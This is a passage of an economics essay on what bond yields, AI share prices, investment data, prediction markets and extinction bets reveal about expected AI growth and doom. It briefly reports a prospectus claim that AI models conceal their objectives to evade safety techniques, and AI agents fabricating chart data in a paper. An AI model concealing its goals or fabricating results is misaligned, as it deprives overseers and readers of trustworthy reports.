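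News about doom could in principle move the ratio by itself if doom is more likely in some inflation states than in others. Andrews and Farboodi don't test this possibility. In the earlier example, an AI boom has a 40% chance of happening and ends in doom half the time, and M equals 1 for survivors. Suppose a boom keeps prices flat for ten years, while without one a dollar loses a fifth of its purchasing power. The inflation-linked bond costs 0.80 and the Treasury costs 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, a ratio of 0.85. If researchers then find a way to make AI safe, the prices rise to 1.00 and 0.88, and the ratio rises to 0.88. Both yields fall and the ratio rises, as in the data, although the only news was about doom. Nobody knows whether investors connect doom with low inflation, but some central bankers expect AI to hold inflation down.

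### The size of the change in beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi also use a simple model to translate the falls in yields into changes in beliefs. They look at forward rates, which here are the rates that today's bond prices imply for loans starting ten years from now. In the model, a change in expected growth or in the yearly chance of doom or post-scarcity moves all these rates by the same amount. Greater uncertainty about growth lowers the rates on longer loans more than the rates on shorter ones.

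They find a parallel fall of about 0.098 percentage points per release and almost no tilt. Only 1.3% of the random sets of dates produced a lower figure. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the model gives:

0.098 = 2 × (fall in expected yearly growth) + (fall in yearly chance of doom or post-scarcity)

If growth explains the whole change in yields, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points per release. If doom and post-scarcity explain it all, their combined yearly chance fell by 0.098 points. A fall of 0.03 points in growth and 0.038 points in the chance of an extreme outcome fits equally well. One equation can't determine two unknowns. The price ratio doesn't provide a second, because it needn't change in response to either kind of news. The model also treats doom and post-scarcity identically.

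Over 30 releases, the figures add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of doom or post-scarcity. In the first case, investors who in 2022 expected 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%. In the second, they must have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.93%, or about 26% per decade, when most of them had probably never considered either outcome. News between releases could have offset some of these changes, but the totals are still hard to believe.

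Andrews and Farboodi also doubt them. The model assumes people can insure against every risk, and it relies on specific formulas for preferences and uncertainty. It also treats growth from AI as independent of the date of doom or post-scarcity, although they acknowledge that more effective AI would probably bring that date closer.

The direction of the change is at least as surprising as its size. Taken literally, the model implies that faster progress in AI made investors expect slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also consider the explanations by Maresca, Caballero, and Kung and co-authors, in which good news about AI can lower yields without lowering expected growth.

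The same basic finding has been interpreted in opposite ways. The title of the 2025 version by Andrews and Farboodi is a question about whether markets believe in transformative AI, and the blog Marginal Revolution introduced it with the single word "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility seriously. Falling yields are poor evidence that each release made investors expect more growth, but yields shouldn't have reacted at all if investors thought AI was irrelevant to the wider economy.

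### Default swaps, corporate bonds and shares

Prices in other markets could help distinguish between the explanations. If AI made the US government more likely to repay its debts, the cost of insuring against a default should have fallen. Spreads on five-year US credit default swaps mostly moved as they did around random dates, apart from some significant changes early in the window around faster releases. This counts somewhat against the explanation by Kung and co-authors, but a swap pays only after a default, and their explanation also relies on lower expected inflation. Swap spreads provide no evidence about doom, because the fair spread doesn't depend on it.

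Yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell around the faster releases, much as Treasury yields did. The extra yield on corporate bonds over Treasuries rose around the slower releases, which may mean that disappointing AI progress made some corporate borrowers look riskier.

Around model releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved as they did around random dates. In theory, share prices could help distinguish changes in expected growth from changes in the expected chance of survival. Consider a share worth 25 times its yearly dividend. If the yearly chance of doom fell permanently by 0.098 percentage points, the share price would rise by about 2.5%. If expected growth fell by 0.049 percentage points instead, and dividends grew in line with consumption, lower interest rates would still raise the price, but only by about 1.2%. This difference is far too small to detect, since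 share prices often move by several percent in six weeks for unrelated reasons. The lack of a clear reaction in share prices therefore doesn't rule out either explanation.

### Open-weight and closed-weight models

The four companies in the main sample kept their leading models closed, so customers could use them but not download them. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added releases from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models.

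After allowing for the general trend, the 30-year Treasury yield was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 days before it. For open releases, it was 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. The difference between closed and open releases is highly significant (p below 0.01), although the rise for open releases is less certain on its own. For all 47 releases together, the effect was close to zero.

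TIPS yields showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, falling 0.07 to 0.10 points after closed releases and rising 0.07 to 0.09 points after open ones. The rest of the movement in Treasury yields came mainly from expected inflation, which moved in the same directions.

These results make it harder to attribute the falls to changed expectations about survival. Investors would have to believe that closed models make doom or post-scarcity less likely and that open models make them more likely. It is unclear why a more powerful closed model would reassure anyone, although some critics consider open models more dangerous because users can remove the safeguards. Björkegren suggests that open models might instead encourage a wider range of companies to borrow and invest, or that release dates might coincide with other market movements.

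Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yield movements between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and releases that pushed it back, which conflicts with the central result of Andrews and Farboodi. Opposite reactions to open and closed models could hide such a difference in a sample that includes both. Among closed models alone, yields seemed to fall more around releases that brought the date forward, but the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fall around releases that brought the date forward, though the result is less statistically significant.

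Yields can also rise overall even if they fall around releases. PIMCO, a large bond investor, reports in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that a long-term real rate fell by about one percentage point in total on 43 release days but rose by about one point over the whole period since January 2023. By October 2026 the ten-year Treasury yield had reached 5.34%, the highest since 2002. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). In August, Yasmin (2026) reported in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank had suggested investors might be expecting an AI productivity boom. These are judgements, and inflation and government deficits also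 pushed yields up in those months. But AI may well raise yields gradually, as companies borrow to build data centres, even if a model release briefly lowers them.

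## What AI share prices say about growth if the world survives

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price hardly moved in response to AI model releases, but the level of AI share prices may still be informative. Investors who pay a lot for a company that earns little today presumably expect it to earn much more later. They count those earnings only in futures where they are alive, still own the shares and have a use for the money. A high price therefore suggests large profits if the world survives, and is compatible with almost any probability that the world doesn't survive.

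Chow and colleagues thought even this was too optimistic. In an appendix to their original essay, they called the attempt to read AI forecasts from share prices "simply futile", mainly because AI that turned against people would make every share worthless. That is a good reason not to estimate extinction risk from share prices, but prices can still provide information about other futures. Their remaining objections are more serious because they apply to those futures. A government might seize a company that built transformative AI, the most important company might not be publicly traded, and faster growth might lower share prices.

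### A company's slice of the economy

Suppose a company's profits equal 1% of total consumption. If the world survives the next ten years, there is a 25% chance of an AI boom that raises the company's profits to 3% of consumption. Without a boom, they stay at 1%. Assume people are not impatient, and leave out s, since including it would lower every price here by the same percentage.

Under the logarithmic rule, a claim on the company's profits in year ten costs 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 1% = 1.5% of today's yearly consumption. The size of the boom doesn't affect this price. If consumption grows tenfold, the company's 3% slice is worth ten times as many dollars, but each dollar is worth a tenth as much to its owner. We can therefore use the price to infer how big a slice of the economy investors expect the company to have, but not how fast the economy will grow.

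With a relative risk aversion of 2, a tenfold boom makes an extra dollar worth a hundredth as much to investors. The claim then costs 0.825% of today's consumption, less than the 1% it would cost if nobody expected a boom. Investors would pay less for the company even though they expected it to triple its share of a much larger economy.

For a share that pays dividends forever, the same effect works through interest rates. If dividends grow by g a year and investors require a yearly return of r, the share costs about 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. Faster growth in the whole economy raises g, but it also raises r by g/σ under the Ramsey rule, where σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. The next table assumes that investors would require 4% a year in an economy without growth and that dividends grow in line with consumption.

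| σ | Price divided by yearly dividend, growth of 2% | The same, growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 50 |

Economists disagree about which row is realistic. Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane for the view that faster growth lowers share prices in practice. (They associate this outcome with a σ above 1, but their own formula for interest rates implies that σ must be below 1.)

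A reader whose tweet they had criticized replied that only relative prices matter. If investors came to expect an AI boom, shares in chip companies should rise relative to other shares, whatever happened to the market as a whole. Relative prices are a better measure because higher interest rates affect both groups of shares. In the example with tenfold growth and a risk aversion of 2, the company's shares cost about 6% more than the average share, relative to current profits. But they would cost 50% more under the logarithmic rule, so it is hard to translate the size of the gap into a forecast.

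The gap can also widen without any growth if one company takes business from others, and it can stay narrow during enormous growth if shareholders don't get the profits. When Chow and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and another reader mentioned a rumour that Microsoft could receive at most $105 billion from its stake. A capped stake like that is worth the same whether AI makes the economy twice as large or a hundred times as large. Fear of government seizure can also keep the gap narrow. It lowers the price of AI shares relative to other assets because seizure, unlike doom, would leave the owners of bonds and other shares with their property.

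### AI shares as insurance

So far, shareholders have become richer along with everyone else. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers investors who lose out. In its model, a singularity is a sudden jump in AI productivity that shifts income from ordinary investors to the owners of private AI companies. Total consumption rises by 50%, but ordinary investors' share of it halves, so they consume a quarter less than before. The dividends of listed AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by only 20%.

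Chen sets relative risk aversion at 4, which makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to these investors after the singularity. They will therefore pay a high price for shares that do well just when they need money. If they could also buy shares in the private companies, they would be better protected, and most of the premium on listed AI shares would disappear. On this reasoning, existing AI shares should become less valuable as insurance if a company such as Anthropic goes public.

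With a 0.5% yearly probability of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost about 15.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares about 11 times. At a 1% probability, they cost 26.5 and 13.3 times their dividends. But a 0.5% yearly chance of a 50% jump in total consumption adds only 0.25 percentage points a year to its expected growth. The people who pay these prices also expect a singularity to make them poorer, so high AI share prices can reflect fear of AI as well as hope for growth.

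Chen also lets some singularities cause extinction. If 20% of them do, the gap between the two kinds of share narrows, because in the model only a singularity can cause extinction. Of 1,000 possible versions of next year, five contain a singularity and one of those five ends in extinction. Among the 999 that leave survivors, only four contain a singularity. The cancellation result still holds, since extinction makes both kinds of share worthless, but extinction also removes one of the futures in which AI shares would otherwise have done best, as in the earlier example of a dangerous AI boom.

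The last row of the table tests this explanation. It uses Chen's equations and the same total extinction risk of 0.1% a year, but makes extinction equally likely with and without a singularity.

| Yearly risk of extinction | AI shares, price divided by dividend | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.40 |
| 0.1%, only through a singularity | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.30 |
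| 0.1%, unrelated to AI | 15.3 | 11.0 | 1.39 |

A risk of catastrophe unrelated to AI cancels out almost completely when AI shares are compared with other shares. A small difference remains because AI shares pay more of their dividends in the distant future, which investors are less likely to live to see.

AI generated most of this paper, as its abstract states. Chen wrote the preface and most of one appendix, and AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced the rest from a page and a half of instructions. Other agents caught fabricated data in the opening chart of an early draft, but they missed an error in a later result about whether households would block AI development. Chen attributes that error to the instructions. Chen also thinks the paper should treat consumption after extinction as undefined rather than zero. At zero consumption, M would be infinite, and its product with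 a payoff of zero would be undefined. None of this affects the ratios above, which anyone can recompute from the published equations.

The model's sensitivity to its assumptions is a bigger problem. If total consumption rises tenfold and the investors' own consumption halves, the insurance becomes so valuable that the model gives AI shares no finite price. The market evidence is also thin. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but Chen acknowledges that part of the difference comes from faster earnings growth rather than a higher price per dollar of earnings.

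### Growth inferred from investment

Companies' own spending offers another way to estimate growth. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that the five will invest about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify that investment.

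They assume that companies invest until one more dollar would earn only the return their investors require. The amount of capital a company wants is then proportional to its productivity. They also assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 merely replaced what had worn out. The companies must therefore have started with a stock worth $620 billion. If productivity multiplies by x, they need to expand this stock to 620x and then keep replacing a quarter of it every year. Setting the total for 2024 to 2027 equal to actual and expected spending, in billions of dollars, gives:

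620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 3 × 0.25x) = 2,452

The solution is an x of about 2.7. It applies only to the AI sector, which made up about 3% of the economy before the boom, so it alone raises GDP by about 5% by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for another boom of the same size in each of two years, each with a 50% probability. One extra boom brings the total increase in GDP to 20%, and two bring it to 58%. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter calls the 50% a coin flip and the best way to model the fact that nobody knows. It doesn't come from investment data.

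The estimate of 2.7 depends much less on survival than a share price does. Investors who fear doom require a higher return, but the required return cancels when Wachter and Wachter compare the capital that companies wanted before and after the boom. A constant risk of doom therefore doesn't affect the estimate. If AI brought a new risk of 1% a year, productivity would have to have risen about 2.8 times, instead of 2.7, to justify the same spending. The correction is small because the equipment lasts only about four years, so a company can recover the cost of its chips even if the world ends in 2040.

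Wachter and Wachter do rely on share prices for the years after 2030. S&P 500 dividends are about 1.06% of share prices, so if investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. The 8% is the 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS plus an assumed 5% extra return on shares. Wachter and Wachter attribute all this growth to AI booms, and so estimate the probability of a boom at about 4% a year.

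This probability is conditional on survival. The TIPS yield already includes any compensation that investors want for the risk of doom, so the 7% is the growth they expect if the world survives. If 40% of booms ended in doom, a 4% chance given survival would mean an unconditional chance of 6.5% under the earlier selection formula. The result is even more sensitive to the assumed extra return on shares. Lowering that return from 5% to 3% would reduce the 4% to under 3%. Applying the growth of the whole S&P 500 to the AI sector is also questionable, since most companies in the index don't build AI.

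Wachter and Wachter's model of interest rates includes disasters, but only ones that reduce consumption by about 15%. On the call, Jessica Wachter mentioned catastrophic outcomes in a single sentence and described AI as a tool like any other.

As Windfall Trust notes, investment is a good measure of what AI companies believe, but those companies could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the present boom with the building of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, when companies built far more than customers wanted. They also warn that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may build as if it will win, so their combined spending exceeds what any consistent forecast would justify.

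Investment and share prices can also diverge when everyone's forecasts are correct. Jessica Wachter sees the companies as "viciously competing" and points out that this may not be great for their share prices. Competing companies would pass much of AI's benefit on to customers, so an investor could correctly expect rapid growth and still have no reason to pay more for the shares.

### The warnings of September 2026

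In the same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. This looked like a test of whether share prices respond to extinction risk. Peck asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Sarma said no, and that whether a company might end civilization doesn't usually come up in meetings.

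Someone who fully believed the warnings could have given the same answer, reasoning that extinction would destroy every other investment too. So could someone who thought the warnings were nonsense or had never considered them. If all three make the same forecast for AI shares in a world that survives, they will value the shares at the same number of bonds, and an observer who sees only their trades can't tell them apart.

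A believer who thinks AI is the source of the danger should value AI shares less, as in Chen's model. But a warning that AI could kill everyone is also evidence that AI is powerful. An investor might have seen a 25% chance of a safe AI boom before the warnings. Afterwards, the investor sees a 40% chance of a boom and expects half of all booms to end in doom. The investor now sees a 20% chance of extinction, but the chance of a boom given survival is still 25%, so AI shares are worth the same relative to bonds as before.

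Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence made a similar point to Peck's, but about revenue. He argued that if AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. He thought the publicity was just what a company would want before selling shares.

The overall level of share prices is a better test than the price of one asset relative to another. Suppose investors had gone from ignoring extinction to expecting a 10% chance of it within the decade and no risk after that. A share worth 25 times its yearly dividend should have lost about 8% of its value. If they had expected the same yearly risk to continue forever, the share should have lost more than a fifth.

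Nothing like this happened. US shares fell early in the week but regained much of the loss on Friday, 11 September, as oil prices eased (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026*, 2026). The S&P 500 rose 0.94% that day. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sell servers to data centres, each gained more than 11% (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The following week, the Nasdaq 100 gained 2.77% and chipmakers rallied (Holloway, *The Weekly Close*, 2026). Bond yields, which should rise if people fear extinction, eased.

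These moves make it unlikely that investors in general suddenly came to share Hubinger's view and acted on it. They don't show whether investors disbelieved the warnings or ignored them. Some fund managers may have believed the warnings but couldn't respond by spending their clients' money. Other investors may have accepted such a risk long before September, in which case the warnings gave them no new reason to trade that week.

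The investors who talked to Peck described risks that shareholders would live to see. Paul Kedrosky said some feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would dilute other shareholders. Mark Malek, Siebert's chief investment officer, worried more about an operational failure like CrowdStrike's faulty update, which wiped out much of the security company's market value.

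### Catastrophic risk in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. American companies must tell buyers what could go wrong, and Anthropic's section on risks is 93 pages long, compared with 38 for SpaceX (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It has almost 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

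Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. The company adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

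Mills considers these the most extreme risk disclosures in the history of share sales. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering and plays down the danger. The two judgements are compatible, because most of the 93 pages cover topics such as competition, regulation, computing contracts and keeping staff.

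We can't infer much from the length or wording about how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is. Jessica Wachter, formerly of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, explained on the call that a company may sell shares in almost any venture as long as it doesn't mislead buyers or omit facts that would change their decisions. A company with outspoken employees and a chief executive who has published a figure would take a legal risk by leaving extinction out, even if its lawyers thought the idea absurd.

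For someone choosing between Anthropic's shares and other investments, extinction is one of the less important risks in the document. If a buyer sees a 5% chance that the company causes an accident that bankrupts it but leaves the buyer alive, Anthropic's shares should be worth about 5% less relative to bonds. A 5% chance of extinction unrelated to Anthropic's success would leave the relative price unchanged.

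Anthropic also warns that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry can pay. That cost matters to shareholders only if enough people survive to make claims. Nolan lists nationalization among the political risks. It too would take Anthropic's profits from its shareholders while other investors kept theirs.

The company's legal form could also limit how much shareholders receive. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If AI made Anthropic enormously profitable, the board could give up some of the profit for that purpose. A buyer who expects this should pay less for the shares, however fast they expect the economy to grow.

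Traders on prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% in response to its third-quarter revenue. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's standards.

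## Bets and contracts designed to put a price on extinction

Share prices are a poor guide to extinction risk, so several people have tried to design a bet on extinction itself. The obvious design, which pays money after extinction, fails completely. The designs that partly work pay out before extinction or in something other than money.

### Contracts that pay if everyone dies

Suppose an exchange sells a contract that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity has died out by then. The payoff Y is zero if anyone survives, and nobody can collect it if no one does. M × Y is therefore zero in every future, so the contract is worth nothing to its buyer whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%.

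The opposite side, No, pays $1 in every future with survivors, just as a safe bond does. Its price depends on whether the exchange pays interest on the money traders put up, not on the actual risk of extinction. If the exchange pays the market rate, No is a sure profit for anyone who lives to collect, so traders will buy it until Yes costs nothing. If it pays no interest, someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay less than three cents today for a dollar in 2100, so Yes could trade as high as 97 cents before anyone had a financial reason to bet against it.

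The real-money exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi have no questions on human extinction, and *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that the easy profit on No is a large part of the reason. Manifold, which uses play money called mana, has many. In June 2026 its question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. The question had drawn about 21 times as much mana as the same user's question on the 2026 basketball champion, so traders were interested in it. But a trader who bought No at 86 and collected 100 in 2100 would earn about 0.2% a year.

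Even a nearer deadline may not make No a better investment than Treasury bonds. With Yes priced at 14% and three and a half years to go, No would return 4.4% a year, less than ten-year Treasury bonds yielded in October 2026.

Manifold's users are aware of this. *The curve of AI death*, by someone who creates questions there, compares the extinction prices to opinion polls, since Yes can't win unless its owners are dead and No ties up mana that could earn more elsewhere. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, called many of them "mana-weighted polls". *Probability of AI-caused disaster* predicts that traders will lean toward No because only No can pay. One exception is a Manifold question on extinction before 2030 whose rules count only biological humans. A commenter pointed out that Yes could pay if everyone had been uploaded to computers.

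If traders followed these incentives, Manifold's price would be close to zero. Instead, it is seven times as high as a comparable forecast on Metaculus, where no money is at stake. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) asked Metaculus forecasters about a slightly broader event, and in October 2025 they put its probability at 2%. A bias toward No would lower Manifold's price, so the gap more likely exists because different people answered the two questions.

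### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work if the person who expects doom gets the money now and pays it back only if the world survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, suggested a version of this in 2007. In Maxwell's summary, in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries*, someone who expects the apocalypse in 2020 receives X dollars a year until then from someone who expects it in 2030. If the world survives 2020, the first person then pays the second 2X dollars a year. Yudkowsky later decided this wouldn't work, but a simpler version needs only one payment in each direction.

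Let the borrower receive X now and owe Y after T years if the world survives, with both amounts adjusted for inflation. Let p be the borrower's probability that the world ends first, and r the real interest rate. If survival were certain, a debt of Y due in T years would cost Y / (1 + r)^T in today's money. The borrower expects to pay it in only a fraction 1 − p of futures, so the bet breaks even when:

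X = (1 − p) × Y / (1 + r)^T

Solving for p gives:

p = 1 − X(1 + r)^T / Y

A borrower who thinks doom is more likely than this gains by accepting. The lender doesn't have to think doom is less likely to gain too, if they would have saved the money anyway. An inflation-linked bond would turn X into X(1 + r)^T, but the lender could collect this only if the world survived, as with the bet. The chance of survival therefore cancels out when comparing the two. A lender who trusts the borrower should prefer the bet whenever Y exceeds X(1 + r)^T, even if the lender expects doom.

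### The Caplan and Yudkowsky bet

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, paid Yudkowsky $100. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for consumer prices, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are living on the Earth's surface. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200.

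At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 grows to $129 over 13 years, so p is 1 − 129/200, or about 35%.

Caplan made a second bet in 2026, with Greg Colbourn. According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), nobody else had tried to make the same bet in the meantime. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The debt again doubles, but in less than four years, so the interest rate is at least 19% a year. The table gives the break-even probability for both bets, treating the second as lasting four years.

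| Real interest rate (r) | Break-even p, Yudkowsky (13 years) | Break-even p, Colbourn (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | Below zero | 27% |

At an interest rate of 2%, Yudkowsky's terms break even if the annual risk of doom is about 3%, and Colbourn's if it is about 14%. Caplan considers Colbourn's bet a much better deal for the lender, but argues that people who fear AI should also prefer it to Yudkowsky's, because AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

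Caplan regards the first bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years without any bet. This is the lender's comparison from above, and it doesn't involve extinction. Caplan would also have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because nobody would be left to pay him. For the same reason, the 35% covers every kind of doom by 2030, not just the kind in the contract.

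### Other reasons to accept or refuse

The formula assumes that the borrower has no cheaper way to get money now. Someone who could borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 4% would owe $167 after 13 years instead of $200, and extinction would cancel that debt too. Someone who instead spent $100 of savings earning 2% would give up only $129. Anyone with savings or good credit therefore has no financial reason to accept Caplan's terms, however likely they think extinction is.

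Bettors may have other reasons for accepting such terms. The 2017 terms required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's winning streak. If Yudkowsky had put the chance of doom at only 10%, he would have expected to lose about $39 in 2017 money by accepting, which is a small amount to pay for publicity.

Colbourn had already accepted a larger bet in 2024. The other side paid €10,000 directly to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Colbourn owes twice that, adjusted for inflation, if still alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn mainly wanted to show that the fear was serious. A donor who thinks money does at least twice as much good now as it will in 2027 should accept such terms even if the chance of extinction is small.

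The value of money to the borrower matters in private bets too. Let v be the usefulness of a dollar today compared with a dollar on the repayment date:

p = 1 − v × X(1 + r)^T / Y

A borrower who already has enough for the next few years gains little from more money now. If v is 0.5, the break-even probability in Yudkowsky's bet rises from 35% to 68%, so someone who thought extinction was 60% likely should refuse. A student who expects to be 55% richer in 2030 has a v of about 1.55 under the logarithmic rule. If no bank would lend to the student, these terms would be acceptable even if the student saw no risk of extinction.

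Ordinary default has a similar effect. If the borrower has a 20% chance of failing to repay in a world that survives, and default carries no penalty, the break-even probability falls to 19%. For Caplan, a default risk of 35% would make the bet no better than an inflation-linked bond. An outsider who knows only the terms can't tell whether they reflect fear of extinction or a risk that the borrower won't repay.

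The interest rate might already include some compensation for the risk of doom. If the 2% reflects a 10% chance of doom over the 13 years, the rate with certain survival would be about 1.2%. Using that rate raises the break-even probability to 42%, because the two chances of survival multiply (0.65 × 0.9 is about 0.58).

Much larger bets would be more informative because few people would spend a fortune on publicity, but a lender who risks a fortune will want security. The blog post by Econlib (2012) argues that the obstacle to such bets is the borrower's trustworthiness, not the apocalypse. It proposes that people who are confident of disaster sell "uninsurance" policies, which bring in a premium now and pay the buyer if the disaster doesn't happen. Sellers could write policies worth up to everything they own. Insurers already cover happy events, such as a golfer winning a tournament's hole-in-one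 prize.

Collateral protects the lender against default but can remove the borrower's reason to bet. If Yudkowsky had to keep $200 in a locked account, the bet would leave him with $100 less to spend before the end, instead of $100 more. A house works better as collateral because its owner can keep living in it, but a homeowner could probably get an ordinary loan against it at far less than 19% a year.

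Caplan thinks people who fear AI would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years if they took their own view seriously, but he has never met one who claims to be doing so. *The curve of AI death* replies that huge debts are a mistake even for people who expect doom soon, because they may survive and be ruined. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 35% still sees a 65% chance of having to repay the debt. The reply is stronger for most people who worry about AI, since even the saver in the earlier example, who faced a 20% risk, gained very little by rearranging a lifetime's spending.

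### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop the idea of prediction markets, looked for an asset that would stay valuable until as close to extinction as possible. In *Refuge Markets*, he proposed selling tickets to a shelter against global disasters, each valid for a certain period. The shelter might be in a mine, with years of food and permanent residents, including forty expert hunter-gatherers. If disaster struck, the staff would seal the entrance with the ticket holders inside. Like the stored food in the earlier example, a ticket would still be useful after banks and courts had collapsed.

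Traders could profit from their tickets without using them. If war began to look likely, other people would pay more for a place, and a trader could sell while money still had value.

The price of a ticket would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore paired each refuge with a nearby resort that offers equally plain living but little protection. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket indicates the level of danger. Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that could supply 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

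Suppose a week at the refuge or the resort is normally worth $500, but people would pay $1 million more to be in the refuge during a week when disaster strikes. If the chance of disaster that week is 1 in 10,000, a refuge ticket is worth an extra $100, which makes it worth 1.2 times as much as a resort ticket. The ratio rises to 1.4 if the chance of disaster doubles, but it also rises to 1.4 if the chance stays the same and the extra amount people would pay doubles to $2 million, so the ratio alone doesn't give the probability.

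Comparing two ratios avoids part of this difficulty. Hanson suggests tickets that are valid only if, for example, governments adopt a plan to cool the climate artificially. If the ratio is 1.2 with the plan and 1.4 without it, traders expect disaster to be twice as likely without it, whatever value they put on a place. This doesn't necessarily mean the plan prevents disasters, since governments might adopt it only in calmer times.

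One reader objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson answered that prices would still be useful if the refuge had a substantial chance of honouring the tickets. If only half of the tickets were honoured, the two ratios would fall to 1.1 and 1.2, and the danger would still look twice as high without the plan. The comparison would mislead only if the plan changed the chance that tickets were honoured.

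Refuge tickets could put a price on pandemics, nuclear wars and failed harvests, as long as the refuge's supplies lasted until people could live outside again. They wouldn't work for the AI disasters that people like Yudkowsky fear most. If an AI could hunt down everyone in the shelters, the refuge would be no safer than the resort, so the risk would lower both ticket prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. A gradual loss of human control would be just as hard to price, because there might be no day on which sealing the doors helped.

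*Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* accepts that refuge tickets might get around the problem of collecting, and that many catastrophes would be slow or survivable. It considers irrationality a bigger problem, because the market does so little to correct it. In the example, someone who overestimates the chance of disaster tenfold would overpay by $900 for each ticket. But someone who thinks disaster is impossible would sell refuge tickets too cheaply, and could do so for decades before anything proved them wrong.

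### Contracts on smaller disasters

A contract on a lesser disaster can pay out normally, because enough people and institutions survive it. *The curve of AI death* proposes a series of questions on how many people AI will kill, from small accidents upward. Extending the curve through the answers would then give an estimate of the chance of extinction.

To extend it, one has to assume a shape. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, found that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same fraction each time the size doubles:

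P(at least N deaths) = P(at least n deaths) × (n / N)^α

The exponent α measures how quickly large disasters become rarer. The table shows what different values imply for a world of 8 billion people.

| α | Chance that a disaster killing at least a million kills everyone | Chance that one killing at least 5% of humanity kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% |

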